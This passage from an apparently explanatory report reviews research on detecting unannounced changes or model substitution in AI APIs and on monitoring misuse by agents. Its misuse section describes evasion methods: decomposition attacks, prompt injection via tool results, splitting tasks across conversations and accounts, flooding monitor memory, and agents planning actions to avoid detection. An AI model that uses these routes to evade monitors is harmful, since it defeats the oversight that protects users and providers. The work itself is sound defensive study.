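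Pooling by account uses the fact that misuse tends to repeat. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 accounts with 20 each, and five of those accounts produced all 100 harmful ones. The provider reviews only accounts with at least four flags. At a 1% false positive rate, about one harmless account in 23,000 reaches four flags by chance. The provider would therefore review all five misusing accounts and about two harmless ones, instead of 10,000 falsely flagged conversations. Even if the detector caught only 50% of harmful conversations, an account with 20 of them would still reach four flags 99.9% of the time.

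But the method depends on how misuse is spread across accounts. If 100 different accounts each have one harmful conversation, the same rule finds practically none of them, and a group can exploit this by dividing its work among many accounts. False flags also cluster more than the calculation assumes. A security firm's ordinary work may trip the monitor every day, which would put its account near the top of any list of flagged accounts. Pooling also fails if a deployer sends all its customers' requests under one identity.

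### Whether a difference matters, and what caused it

With enough samples, a change test will detect any difference in what it measures, including differences no customer would notice. Log probability tracking, for example, can pick up a single step of further training. A test can also miss changes that customers would notice. If a provider made a model's answers shorter at busy times but left the first token unchanged, a test that checks only the first token would miss it. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed, which has no fixed relation to the damage a change does.

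Some tests let the user build in a tolerance. Richter and colleagues replace the hypothesis P = Q with the hypothesis that the two distributions of scores are at most ε apart. In the betting game, they divide the bettor's wealth by exp(ε) for every prompt, so the bettor has to win more than a small change would allow just to break even. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses a similar tolerance for deciding on an update when correct labels are expensive. An automatic predictor estimates the result for every prompt, a few purchased labels correct its errors, and the bettor profits only if the corrected estimate exceeds a tolerance δ. Users have to choose ε or δ themselves, based on what matters to their business. A shop, for example, might accept a three-point drop in the tone of its replies but no drop in whether refunds go to the right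 person.

The tests also can't show what caused a change. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish a new model from new hardware. Miao and colleagues found that a relay serving the correct model with altered settings could fail their test, and they state that the test alone can't distinguish a swapped model from added tools, document retrieval or other changes in the serving software. They offer a follow-up that compares the relay's answers with those of several candidate models and selects the model under which the answers are most probable. If the follow-up assumes that the relay has swapped the model for every request, it always selects one of the candidates, even if the real cause was a new system prompt. To narrow down the cause, a deployer has to vary the conditions itself, for instance by sending the same probes directly to the provider and through the relay on the same day.

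## Experiments with deliberately altered models

When a test of a live service raises an alarm, an outsider usually can't find out whether it was correct, and a month without alarms could mean either that nothing changed or that the test missed a change. To measure how often a test is right, researchers run a model with published weights on their own computers, alter it in a known way and check whether the test detects the alteration. They also compare the original model with itself to measure how often the test raises false alarms.

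To compare the sensitivity of different tests, researchers need to alter models by graded amounts, because almost any test can detect a completely different model. Chauvin and colleagues knew of no benchmark with graded changes when they developed logprob tracking, so they built one called TinyChange.

### The TinyChange benchmark

TinyChange makes 58 variants of a model. Twenty come from fine-tuning on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 example conversations. Half of these use ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and half use low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Another 22 come from pruning, which sets weights to zero. The share of weights pruned ranges from one in 1,024 to all of them, starting with the smallest or choosing at random. The last 16 come from adding random noise to every weight, doubling its strength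 each time.

The training conversations are real exchanges between users and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose them because they resemble what the tested models would write, so the changes from training on them are hard to detect. The researchers expect most updates to commercial models to be subtle too.

The researchers' first experiment used 290 variants of five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They tested each variant against its original 1,000 times and each original against itself 1,000 times, with ten answers per prompt on each side. They mixed their prompts with random chat traffic to imitate a busy server.

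The experiments compared three methods. The first, logprob tracking, used the one-letter prompt "x". The second, Gao and colleagues' model equality testing, used 50-token answers to 25 prompts. The third compared how often the two versions correctly answered each of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra from MMLU, a widely used test of models' knowledge.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, sent and received | Cost per year |
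|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one answer per prompt per hour. At that rate, collecting the answers for one side of a test takes ten hours. A deployer who wanted ten answers per prompt every hour would pay ten times as much, or $1.40 a year for logprob tracking and more than $3,000 a year for the algebra questions.

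The AUCs of logprob tracking and the algebra questions are close, and their intervals overlap. The methods differ much more in the smallest change they can detect. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of at least 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was pruned, the mildest level in the benchmark. The algebra questions reached that AUC only when about one weight in 16 was pruned, and model equality testing only when one in two was. Longer prompts hardly improved logprob tracking, and the longest one tried, at 33 tokens, raised the AUC by only about one percentage point over the prompt "x".

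### Detection from output text alone

Chauvin and colleagues later tested B3IT, their border-input method for endpoints that don't return logprobs, on nine open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion weights. They found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 short prompts per model. Each test used five of these, with 50 stored reference answers and three new answers for each input.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year. The next best method that reads only text, model equality testing at temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Logprob tracking was somewhat more accurate than B3IT. On models fine-tuned for a single step, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87. It did better with ten answers to each of five border inputs than with 50 answers to one.

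These results are not directly comparable with those in the table because the B3IT study used different models and a wider range of changes, from much weaker noise to fine-tuning that lasted eight times as long. The average AUC depends on that range. For example, a detector that averages 0.9 over 16 noise levels would average 0.71 if the test also included 15 weaker levels that it couldn't detect at all. The B3IT study also gave every method 50 reference answers per prompt instead of ten and retuned the older methods, which is how model equality testing could do better than before at less than half the cost.

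The prices also cover different numbers of requests. Logprob tracking costs $0.14 for one request an hour, while B3IT costs $2.20 for 15 requests an hour, a complete set of new answers. Per request, the two methods cost about the same.

### Why low-rank fine-tuning is hard to see

All three methods in the logprob study had difficulty detecting low-rank fine-tuning, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to its small weight updates. In their smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one low-rank step. It took 256 low-rank steps to move them about as far as one ordinary step.

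An update to a table of weights is a sum of separate components with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, and its total size is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …). A low-rank update can have only a few components, at most eight in TinyChange. The best such approximation of a full update keeps the eight largest components and drops the rest, so it is always smaller than the full update.

However, a provider may train a model much more heavily than in TinyChange. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, also used low-rank fine-tuning, but with 64 components and 100 times the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Their test detected the change before the model had finished its first pass through 500 examples. Gentle low-rank fine-tuning is therefore hard to detect, but training meant to give a model new behaviour may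 well be detectable.

### Tests for a substituted model

Zhu and colleagues designed their test to check whether an endpoint serves the model it names. The auditor needs a genuine copy of that model on its own hardware, which limits the test to models with published weights. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once each and generates 100 answers to each prompt locally. It then scores every answer by how far down its tokens appear in the local model's list of likely tokens, and records where the endpoint's answer to each prompt ranks among the local ones. The ranks spread evenly from bottom to top if both sides run the same model, and bunch together if the two sides differ in some way.

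In the experiments, a simulated provider replaced the real model for some share of requests, from none to all. Zhu and colleagues summarised each result as the power averaged over all these shares. This differs from the AUC used so far, because here a test that ignored the data and raised an alarm 5% of the time would score 0.05. They compared their test with a version of model equality testing that used the same number of requests:

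| Change | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits per weight | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits per weight | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

Neither test reliably detected 8-bit quantisation, and for two of the three models the rank-based test did no better than chance. Results also depended on the prompts. With 4-bit quantisation of the model Gemma, the rank-based test scored 0.39 on ordinary chat but only 0.14 on programming tasks.

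Sending more requests may make changes easier to detect. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check. It detected a new model family, a new version, new serving software and 8-bit quantisation of a 14-billion-weight model at the first check after each change, but took 18 hourly checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

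The distributional fingerprint audit, a multiple-choice test by Miao and colleagues, needs no local copy of the model, so it also works for commercial models with secret weights. In their October 2026 study, they secretly replaced each of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with each of the others, which gave 240 pairs. An audit used 250 requests, 50 for each of five questions, and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analysed. The reference took 5,000 requests and cost between $0.06 and $0.96, but an auditor can reuse it.

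For those four models, the audit made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. But 15 of every 16 cases were substitutions, so a test that rejected everything would have been right 94% of the time. A score of 99.5% means that the audit missed very few substitutions, but its false positive rate could still have been as high as 8%, above the 5% that Miao and colleagues aimed for. With only ten answers per question, the audit scored 91.5% on the model GLM-5.3, worse than rejecting everything.

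Identifying the substitute model took even fewer requests. In simulations that drew on the stored answers, ten answers per question were enough to identify the correct model among 15 candidates 99.9% of the time. When the relay swapped the model for half of all requests, 50 answers per question were enough to estimate that share with a typical error of six percentage points.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) covers a larger group, 165 commercially served models, and collected all its data for under $35. Its identity check used about 120 one-token requests and had an equal error rate of 10.6%, meaning that false alarms and misses each occurred at that rate. This may be accurate enough for an occasional check of a suspicious relay, but an hourly check would produce two or three false alarms a day.

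### Alarms when the model is the same

Most of these tests check whether an endpoint serves model A or model B. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where the answers vary although the provider considers the model unchanged. Miao and colleagues created such cases by changing the system prompt or settings in 26 ways while keeping the model the same. They ran 100 audits for each combination of model and change.

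The audit often rejected the endpoint even after small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, a slightly different temperature or a shorter limit on answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the least affected, with a rejection rate of at most 31% under any small change. The other three models were frequently rejected under some small changes. When the system prompt asked for a change of style, such as lowercase answers or JSON (a data format), the audit rejected DeepSeek's model at least 99% of the time. Large changes, such as a new persona or a very low temperature, led to rejection in nearly every case, although Claude and DeepSeek's model each passed every audit under a few of them.

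The audit is working as designed here, because a new system prompt can change which option a model prefers. But a deployer that treats the rejection as proof of fraud would accuse an honest relay. The deployer can avoid some of these alarms by recording the reference with the same prompt and settings it uses later, but it can't match settings that the seller changes without telling anyone.

Harmless formatting differences can also trigger an alarm. Zhu and colleagues found a service that left out the space at the start of each answer. Model equality testing, which compared the answers character by character, raised an alarm every time. After they put the space back, the test raised an alarm only 21% of the time.

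*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to solve this by comparing an endpoint with a set of legitimate configurations. The auditor measures how unlikely each answer is under a local copy of the model, then adjusts a single temperature so that the answers as a group are about as unlikely as expected. This removes most of the effect of a changed setting, which shifts all the answers together. Answers from a substitute model tend to stand out individually, so the auditor counts those that are still more than three standard deviations too unlikely. The auditor raises an alarm if this count is higher than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 configurations.

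On 26 honest endpoints, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers then used a substitute model to answer 10% of 200 requests. With short answers and fixed settings, the new method detected the substitution 33% of the time for a Qwen model and 89% for a Gemma model. The rank-based test and model equality testing, recalibrated to tolerate the same configurations, never detected it. With longer answers and default settings, the new method's detection rates rose to 69% for Qwen and 100% for Gemma. The Qwen substitute was an older version of the same model, served by another provider. When the developer's own platform served that older version, the method never detected the swap.

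### From small open models to commercial services

The evidence on very small changes comes from models with at most 9 billion weights, because researchers can't prune one weight in a thousand from a commercial model and serve the result through its API. Miao and colleagues tested commercial models, but only with complete replacements and changed settings. Larger models, spread over many machines, may have noisier logprobs or fewer usable border inputs. TinyChange alters only the weights, so it can't measure how well a test detects a stricter filter, a new system prompt or a routing fault.

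If a model reasons before it answers, B3IT reads the first word of the reasoning, so Chauvin and colleagues could not use it on two endpoints that hid the reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter. This makes one-token tests more expensive, although logprob tracking with one request an hour would still cost less than $2 a year. All these tests also assume that the seller treats test requests like any others, but a dishonest seller might not.

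### Whether a deployer benefits from so much sensitivity

The pruning results suggest that many detectable changes have little practical effect. Logprob tracking detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, but the model's algebra scores showed no drop until about one weight in 16 was gone. Between these levels, a deployer would get alarms about a model that did algebra about as well as before. But the exam covered only algebra, and a model's tone or refusals can change even when its algebra ability doesn't.

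Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, because it can make research impossible to reproduce. A researcher who needs identical conditions for a year-long study would want to know about every change, but the furniture shop wants to know whether customers still get the right refunds.

Alarms can also become too frequent to be useful. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found a difference in 14, which they attribute to quantisation and low-level software. Leshin and colleagues monitored one live provider that triggered an alarm at nearly every check. By contrast, Chauvin and colleagues applied a strict rule to live endpoints and detected less than one change per endpoint a year. The number of alarms therefore depends heavily on the threshold and on how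 much the endpoint normally varies. A deployer can measure that variation by running the test for a few weeks before acting on its results.

A sensitive test is most useful to the shop as an easy check that triggers a more laborious one. After each alarm, the shop would rerun a fixed set of its own tasks, perhaps the 340 that can reveal a fall from 90% to 85%. If alarms come twice a year, this saves much of the grading that weekly reruns would require. If they come every day, the shop would do better to ignore them and rerun its tasks weekly.

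## Experiments on detecting misuse

Testers choose the prompts when they check a service for changed behaviour, but a misuse monitor has to assess whatever users send, almost all of which is harmless. Its designers first have to decide whether to base each judgement on one message, one conversation, one account's history or the traffic of many accounts. Reading more can reveal misuse that would otherwise be missed, but it costs more and includes more harmless material that the monitor can mistake for misuse.

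### One message at a time

The cheapest monitor scores each message separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations, including this design, on about 6,200 traces of agents, which are models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results.

The traces cover decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, and prompt injection through tool results such as emails. For comparison, the benchmark also includes harmless series of requests, and runs in which the agent ignored a planted instruction it had read.

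The one-message monitor is a language model that rates how harmful the action in the agent's latest message is, on a scale from 1 to 10. It reached an AUC of 0.90 on decomposition attacks and 0.92 on injections, which is high for a monitor without memory. An agent carrying out a harmful plan often has to do something recognisably harmful, such as collecting passwords, which is probably why the monitor can detect it even when every request looked innocent. But at a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless traces, the monitor missed about a fifth of each kind of attack.

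### One conversation

A monitor that rereads the conversation so far before judging each message can connect a request with what came before. In a trace of 70 equally long messages, it reads about 35 times as much text as a monitor that reads each message once.

Pramod and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for such a monitor. A content monitor rates how malicious the conversation's overall intention is, while an action monitor reads the same text but rates only what the agent is doing now. They also tried a two-step version of the action monitor, in which one model call copies out relevant passages and another rates them.

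A flag also has to come at the right time. A flag raised after an agent has sent stolen data is too late to get the data back, while one raised on the first message interrupts a user who may have done nothing wrong. The benchmark therefore marks a harm window in each harmful trace, from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it executes the overall goal.

In one 72-message trace, for example, a user gets an agent to run a phishing scheme to steal employees' passwords. The agent drafts the email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and forwards the stolen data at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68. The median window is ten messages long for decomposition attacks and two for injections.

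The table shows the results when one language model, Gemma 4, ran all the monitors. Both percentages are the best each monitor could achieve while flagging at most 10% of harmless traces.

| Monitor | Threat | AUC | Harmful traces flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, action | Decomposition | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, content | Decomposition | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
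| Whole conversation, action | Decomposition | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Two-step | Decomposition | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |
| One message, action | Injection | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, content | Injection | 0.52 | No workable threshold | – |
| Whole conversation, action | Injection | 0.99 | Over 99% | 95% |
| Two-step | Injection | 0.99 | Over 99% | 90% |

The content monitor fails on injections because every injection trace contains the planted malicious instruction, including the harmless traces in which the agent ignores it. The monitor therefore gives both kinds of trace a high score. It gave the top score to 63% of the harmless traces, so any threshold that flags anything also flags all of those. The action monitor rates whether the agent obeyed, which is what separates the two groups. In a decomposition attack, the malice is in the user's own requests, so both monitors work.

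This matters to any deployer whose assistant reads text from strangers. If someone plants a hostile sentence in a review of the shop's best-selling table, a content monitor may raise an alarm in every conversation where the assistant reads that review. The shop needs only one alert to delete the review, and it has no reason to block the customers.

Ready-made safety classifiers are also weaker on injections. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 on decomposition attacks but only 0.80 and 0.63 on injections. Their categories describe kinds of harmful content, and none covers an agent obeying an instruction its user never gave. More reasoning did not help much either. When Pramod and colleagues asked content monitors to reason step by step about decomposition attacks, the monitors wrote 38 to 113 times as much text on one model and their AUC fell slightly, while on another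 model it rose by at most 0.04.

A monitor can have a high AUC and still flag at the wrong time, because the AUC uses the highest score anywhere in a trace. A flag at message 1 or message 71 counts as much as one at message 25. On decomposition attacks, the content monitor had the highest AUC in the table but the smallest share of first flags inside the window. Almost all the flags outside the window came too early.

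Some of these early flags are less serious than they look. The content monitor often flagged a user's request one message before the agent acted on it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores for the agent's own messages, the share of its flags inside the window rose from 17% to 41%. They also examined 21 earlier flags from three monitors. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, which they define as happening before the window. Only one was plainly a mistake.

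The percentages in the table are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the results. When they fixed a threshold beforehand on separate harmless traces, the action monitor's share inside the window fell from 43% to 21%. A deployer also has to choose its threshold beforehand, so it should expect something closer to 21%. Flagging 10% of harmless conversations would also be impractical when misuse is rare. At a limit of 2%, the first three monitors in the table had a workable threshold in only one of their six tests, because too many harmless traces tied for the top score.

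Refusals cause false alarms too. Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful traces, cut each one just before the agent's first harmful step and added a refusal. On most models, the action monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these edited traces. The content monitor flagged more than 80% on nearly every model and usually rated the refusal itself at 8 or 9 out of 10. It can treat an agent's refusal of a seemingly fraudulent request as evidence of fraud.

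### Reading activations instead of text

Running a second language model at every step of an agent's work is slow and takes a lot of compute. A provider can use less compute by running a small classifier on its own model's activations as they arise, since the model already computes them for every token. Researchers also call these classifiers probes, but they are unrelated to the test requests of the same name.

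Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a cyber misuse classifier for Beam, a model with 501 billion weights from Reflection AI. The classifier has about 350,000 weights. At each token, it compresses 5,120 activations into 64 numbers, uses them to update a running memory of the conversation and computes a harm score, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of a sentence.

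Researchers trained an activation classifier on about 52,000 conversations, divided into more than a million labelled chunks that each contained one request, action or explanation. They then compared it with text monitors on 6,282 other conversations, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. The classifier flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks, and the best text monitor, the language model Kimi K3, flagged 72.7%.

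The gap almost disappears for whole conversations (94.1% against 92.6%), because a monitor that misses one harmful chunk can still catch the conversation by flagging another. At this setting, the classifier's main advantage is locating the harm, which helps a provider that wants to stop one answer and let the rest of the work continue. Under a stricter limit, with only 1% of harmless conversations flagged, the classifier also caught more harmful conversations, 80.2% against 64.9%.

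The classifier had an advantage in the comparison because the same procedure labelled its training data and the test data, while the text monitors were general-purpose models given a written policy and one call per chunk. The classifier also flagged more of the chunks labelled harmless, 10.8% against 7.2%, but when Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged ones from harmful conversations, many did seem to contain harm.

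Late flags were more common here than in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues. The first flag came before the first harmful chunk in 10% of harmful conversations, within it in 56% and after it in 28%. The remaining 6% received no flag.

The classifier takes little compute to run. On a test server with 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the model's output by 4.8% when the two shared chips and by 0.6% when the classifier had its own chip. On shared chips, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

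Providers can also use a classifier that costs little to run as the first of two stages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes activation classifiers that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. When these classifiers passed their least certain 8% of cases to a language model, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first stage can be fairly crude because it sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them, so its false alarms don't annoy users. That system needed 5.4 times less computing than a single-stage classifier of similar robustness. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run pipelines that start with an activation classifier.

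A deployer that rents a model through an API can't use activation classifiers on it, because only whoever runs the model can read its activations. The deployer could instead pass its transcripts through an open model on its own machines and read that model's activations. Alfano and colleagues did something similar when they trained on conversations that other models had written. But the deployer would then have to pay to run a second model, which is the expense that activation classifiers are meant to avoid.

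### One account over time

An attacker can also split a task across several conversations, since the agent usually starts each one without memory of the others while the attacker keeps the results. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this helps by trying two harmful tasks on nine models. They counted a run as successful if it met at least half of the criteria for the finished product. The success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one message, 26% over several turns of one conversation and 37.4% over separate conversations. Two of the nine models resisted about equally well in all three cases.

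The detector Magnet records which capabilities each account has obtained. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a page. A language model then reads the assistant's side of each conversation and marks which of the listed capabilities the assistant supplied. Magnet adds these permanently to the account's inventory and flags the account once it has a set share of the capabilities for any one attack. If that share is three out of four, an account that obtains one capability in January, another in March and a third in June triggers a flag in June.

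Magnet ignores what users say about their purpose, because anyone can claim to be a student or a film-maker. It also uses very little memory, because it stores a yes or no for each capability instead of old conversations.

On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. Magnet caught 75.0%, and its reported scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct. Both detectors would have a far lower share of correct flags on real traffic, where attackers make up a tiny fraction of accounts.

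Isak and Dressman also tested a detector that keeps only the 20 most suspicious messages from an account's history. They modelled it on *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of 26 attack types that span several conversations. This detector caught 72.0% of the attacks. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's lead over it is about five attacks, too few to show that Magnet is better.

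The stronger argument for Magnet is that an attacker can flood a limited memory with copies of one message. With 25 copies of one conversation's messages, the other detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the other detector did better with 5 or 15 copies than with none, so these figures are noisy.

A permanent inventory may also cause more false alarms over time. A web agency that builds login pages, writes marketing emails and hosts sites will eventually collect most of the parts of a phishing kit. If the furniture shop sends all its customers' requests to the provider under one identity, their inventories merge, which could cause a false alarm even if no single customer has done anything suspicious. Magnet also can't recognise an attack that no expert has listed, and an attacker can avoid it by using several accounts.

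### Many accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues presented a monitor that looks for patterns across accounts. To test it, they built an attack that splits a harmful cybersecurity task into ordinary-looking jobs for agents in separate accounts. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor that read one agent's context at a time caught this attack only about 20% of the time, but caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation.

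Comparing each new request with every earlier one would take too long on a busy service. The stateful monitor compares it with summaries of groups instead:

1. Score. A standard monitor rates how suspicious the request is, from 0 to 1.
2. Embed. Another model turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. Assign. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the closest cluster and shifts its centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
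4. Accumulate. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, and the monitor adds up the highest scores.
5. Escalate. If the request is suspicious in itself or the cluster's total passes a threshold, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries from other accounts. It then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose the monitor escalates a single request that scores 0.8, or a cluster whose top three scores add up to 1.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. None reaches 0.8 alone, but together they total 1.6, so the third request triggers a review. Under the instructions for that review, evidence from different sessions counts for more than repetition within a single session.

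Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in harmless records of coding agents and web chats, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
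| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack can make a lot of progress before the first refusal, so Brown and colleagues also counted the harmful turns before that refusal. For attacks the monitor missed, they used the attack's full length. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the 99th percentile of this count fell from 37.2 turns to 25.4. At this setting, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many attacks.

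About 99% of requests experienced almost no extra delay, because the monitor rarely called the model that reads across accounts.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over a standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show by how much, because its two halves use different false positive rates, but both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even in the experiment, a monitor that refused 1.47% of 27,200 harmless conversations wrongly refused about 400.

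For two months, six people who could see the monitor's scores and clusters tried to defeat it. They found that varying the vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by searching several related clusters at once and ranking the stored evidence. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, because attackers tend to reuse variants of a prompt that works. Brown and colleagues warn that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

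Harmless accounts also behave alike, which makes any monitor of groups hard to calibrate. After the bad batch of tables, hundreds of the shop's customers would send nearly the same question in the same week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) covers a related problem, in which many accounts together collect a model's answers in order to copy it. It advises providers to set thresholds using whole past weeks of traffic and never by shuffling accounts, because shuffling destroys the coordination that exists among harmless accounts. Even then, providers should expect about twice the nominal number of false alarms. Detection fell sharply for every method tested when an attacker increased activity slowly, because the monitor's baseline shifted with the attack. The paper recommends keeping a frozen copy of the old baseline for comparison.

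A deployer can run an account-level or cross-account monitor on its own customers if it records which customer sent each request, but it can't see other deployers' traffic.

### Simulated traffic and disputed labels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from traffic that researchers assembled or generated. In the unified benchmark, one Gemma model generated every agent's replies and every tool's output, so the monitors may have learned to recognise Gemma's habits as much as misuse. Isak and Dressman's harmless cases were public chat logs and failed attack attempts. Brown and colleagues' harmless traffic probably contained little legitimate security work, which monitors most easily mistake for an attack.

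Alfano and colleagues could partly measure how their classifier's performance differed between simulated and deployment data, because their test set included both. At the 5% setting, the classifier caught 97.8% of harmful conversations in the simulated data and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless ones. On the deployment data, it caught 92.5% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. It wrongly flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users.

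Simulated attackers may also be weaker than real ones. When Pramod and colleagues had a model reword recorded attacks to evade the monitors, it succeeded in at most 5 of 40 cases, but it couldn't change what the agent had already done. They cite another benchmark in which the agent itself is the attacker and plans its actions to avoid detection. There, a monitor limited to 1% false positives missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten attempts.

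The results also depend on what the researchers count as misuse. Brown and colleagues treated exploit exercises from security competitions as forbidden because they needed realistic tasks to detect. They do not claim that a provider should refuse such exercises, and they warn in their instructions to the monitor that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. Under this policy, a security firm's staff would be misusing the service by doing work that another policy would allow.

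The point where harm begins is also uncertain. When two models labelled the same 40 traces, they chose exactly the same starting message in only 67.5% of them. Alfano and colleagues left chunks unlabelled and excluded them from the scores if their labelling procedure did not establish whether they were harmful. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases that a human reviewer would find hardest. Pramod and colleagues count a flag on a refused request as a false alarm, but a provider might want to know that a customer keeps making such requests.

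Deployers can avoid some of these disputes by monitoring for breaches of their own rules. The furniture shop can check the trace of every refund for a real order and a photograph of the damage, even if it never settles what counts as a harmful question about computer security.

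## Measuring live services from outside

Unlike researchers who alter a model themselves and know what they changed, someone who measures a live service sees only its answers, and usually nobody confirms afterwards whether anything changed.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of this kind. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only yes or no. That version called nearly every number composite, which was correct for half of them.

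The paper's first version had used 500 numbers, all prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could do well on such a test by always guessing "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all composite. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the paper did not show a loss of capability.

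In the revised test, half of the numbers were composite and the March version still did much better than the June version. The choice of composites probably explains most of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, but about 95% of composites in the range have one. The March version could often identify these easier cases, for example when a number was even. Its lead on ordinary numbers was therefore real, but the June version may still have been able to do the task. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March version scored only 59.6%, so about three quarters of the fall could be due to skipping the reasoning, which a different prompt might have restored.

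Narayanan and Kapoor add that a change in behaviour can break a product, as a loss of capability can, because developers build their products around prompts that work. The distinction matters more when repairing the product, since a deployer may be able to fix changed behaviour with a new prompt but needs a different model to restore a lost capability.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI openly presented as different. To find unannounced changes, a tester has to query the same endpoint repeatedly, which is expensive with benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues cite DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their method reads the logprobs of a single token, which made it affordable to monitor many endpoints for months.

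### Hourly tracking of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. Under their strict rule for live endpoints, they counted a change only when the logprobs shifted substantially, both in absolute terms and compared with the endpoint's usual variation.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. An endpoint-year is one endpoint tracked for one year.

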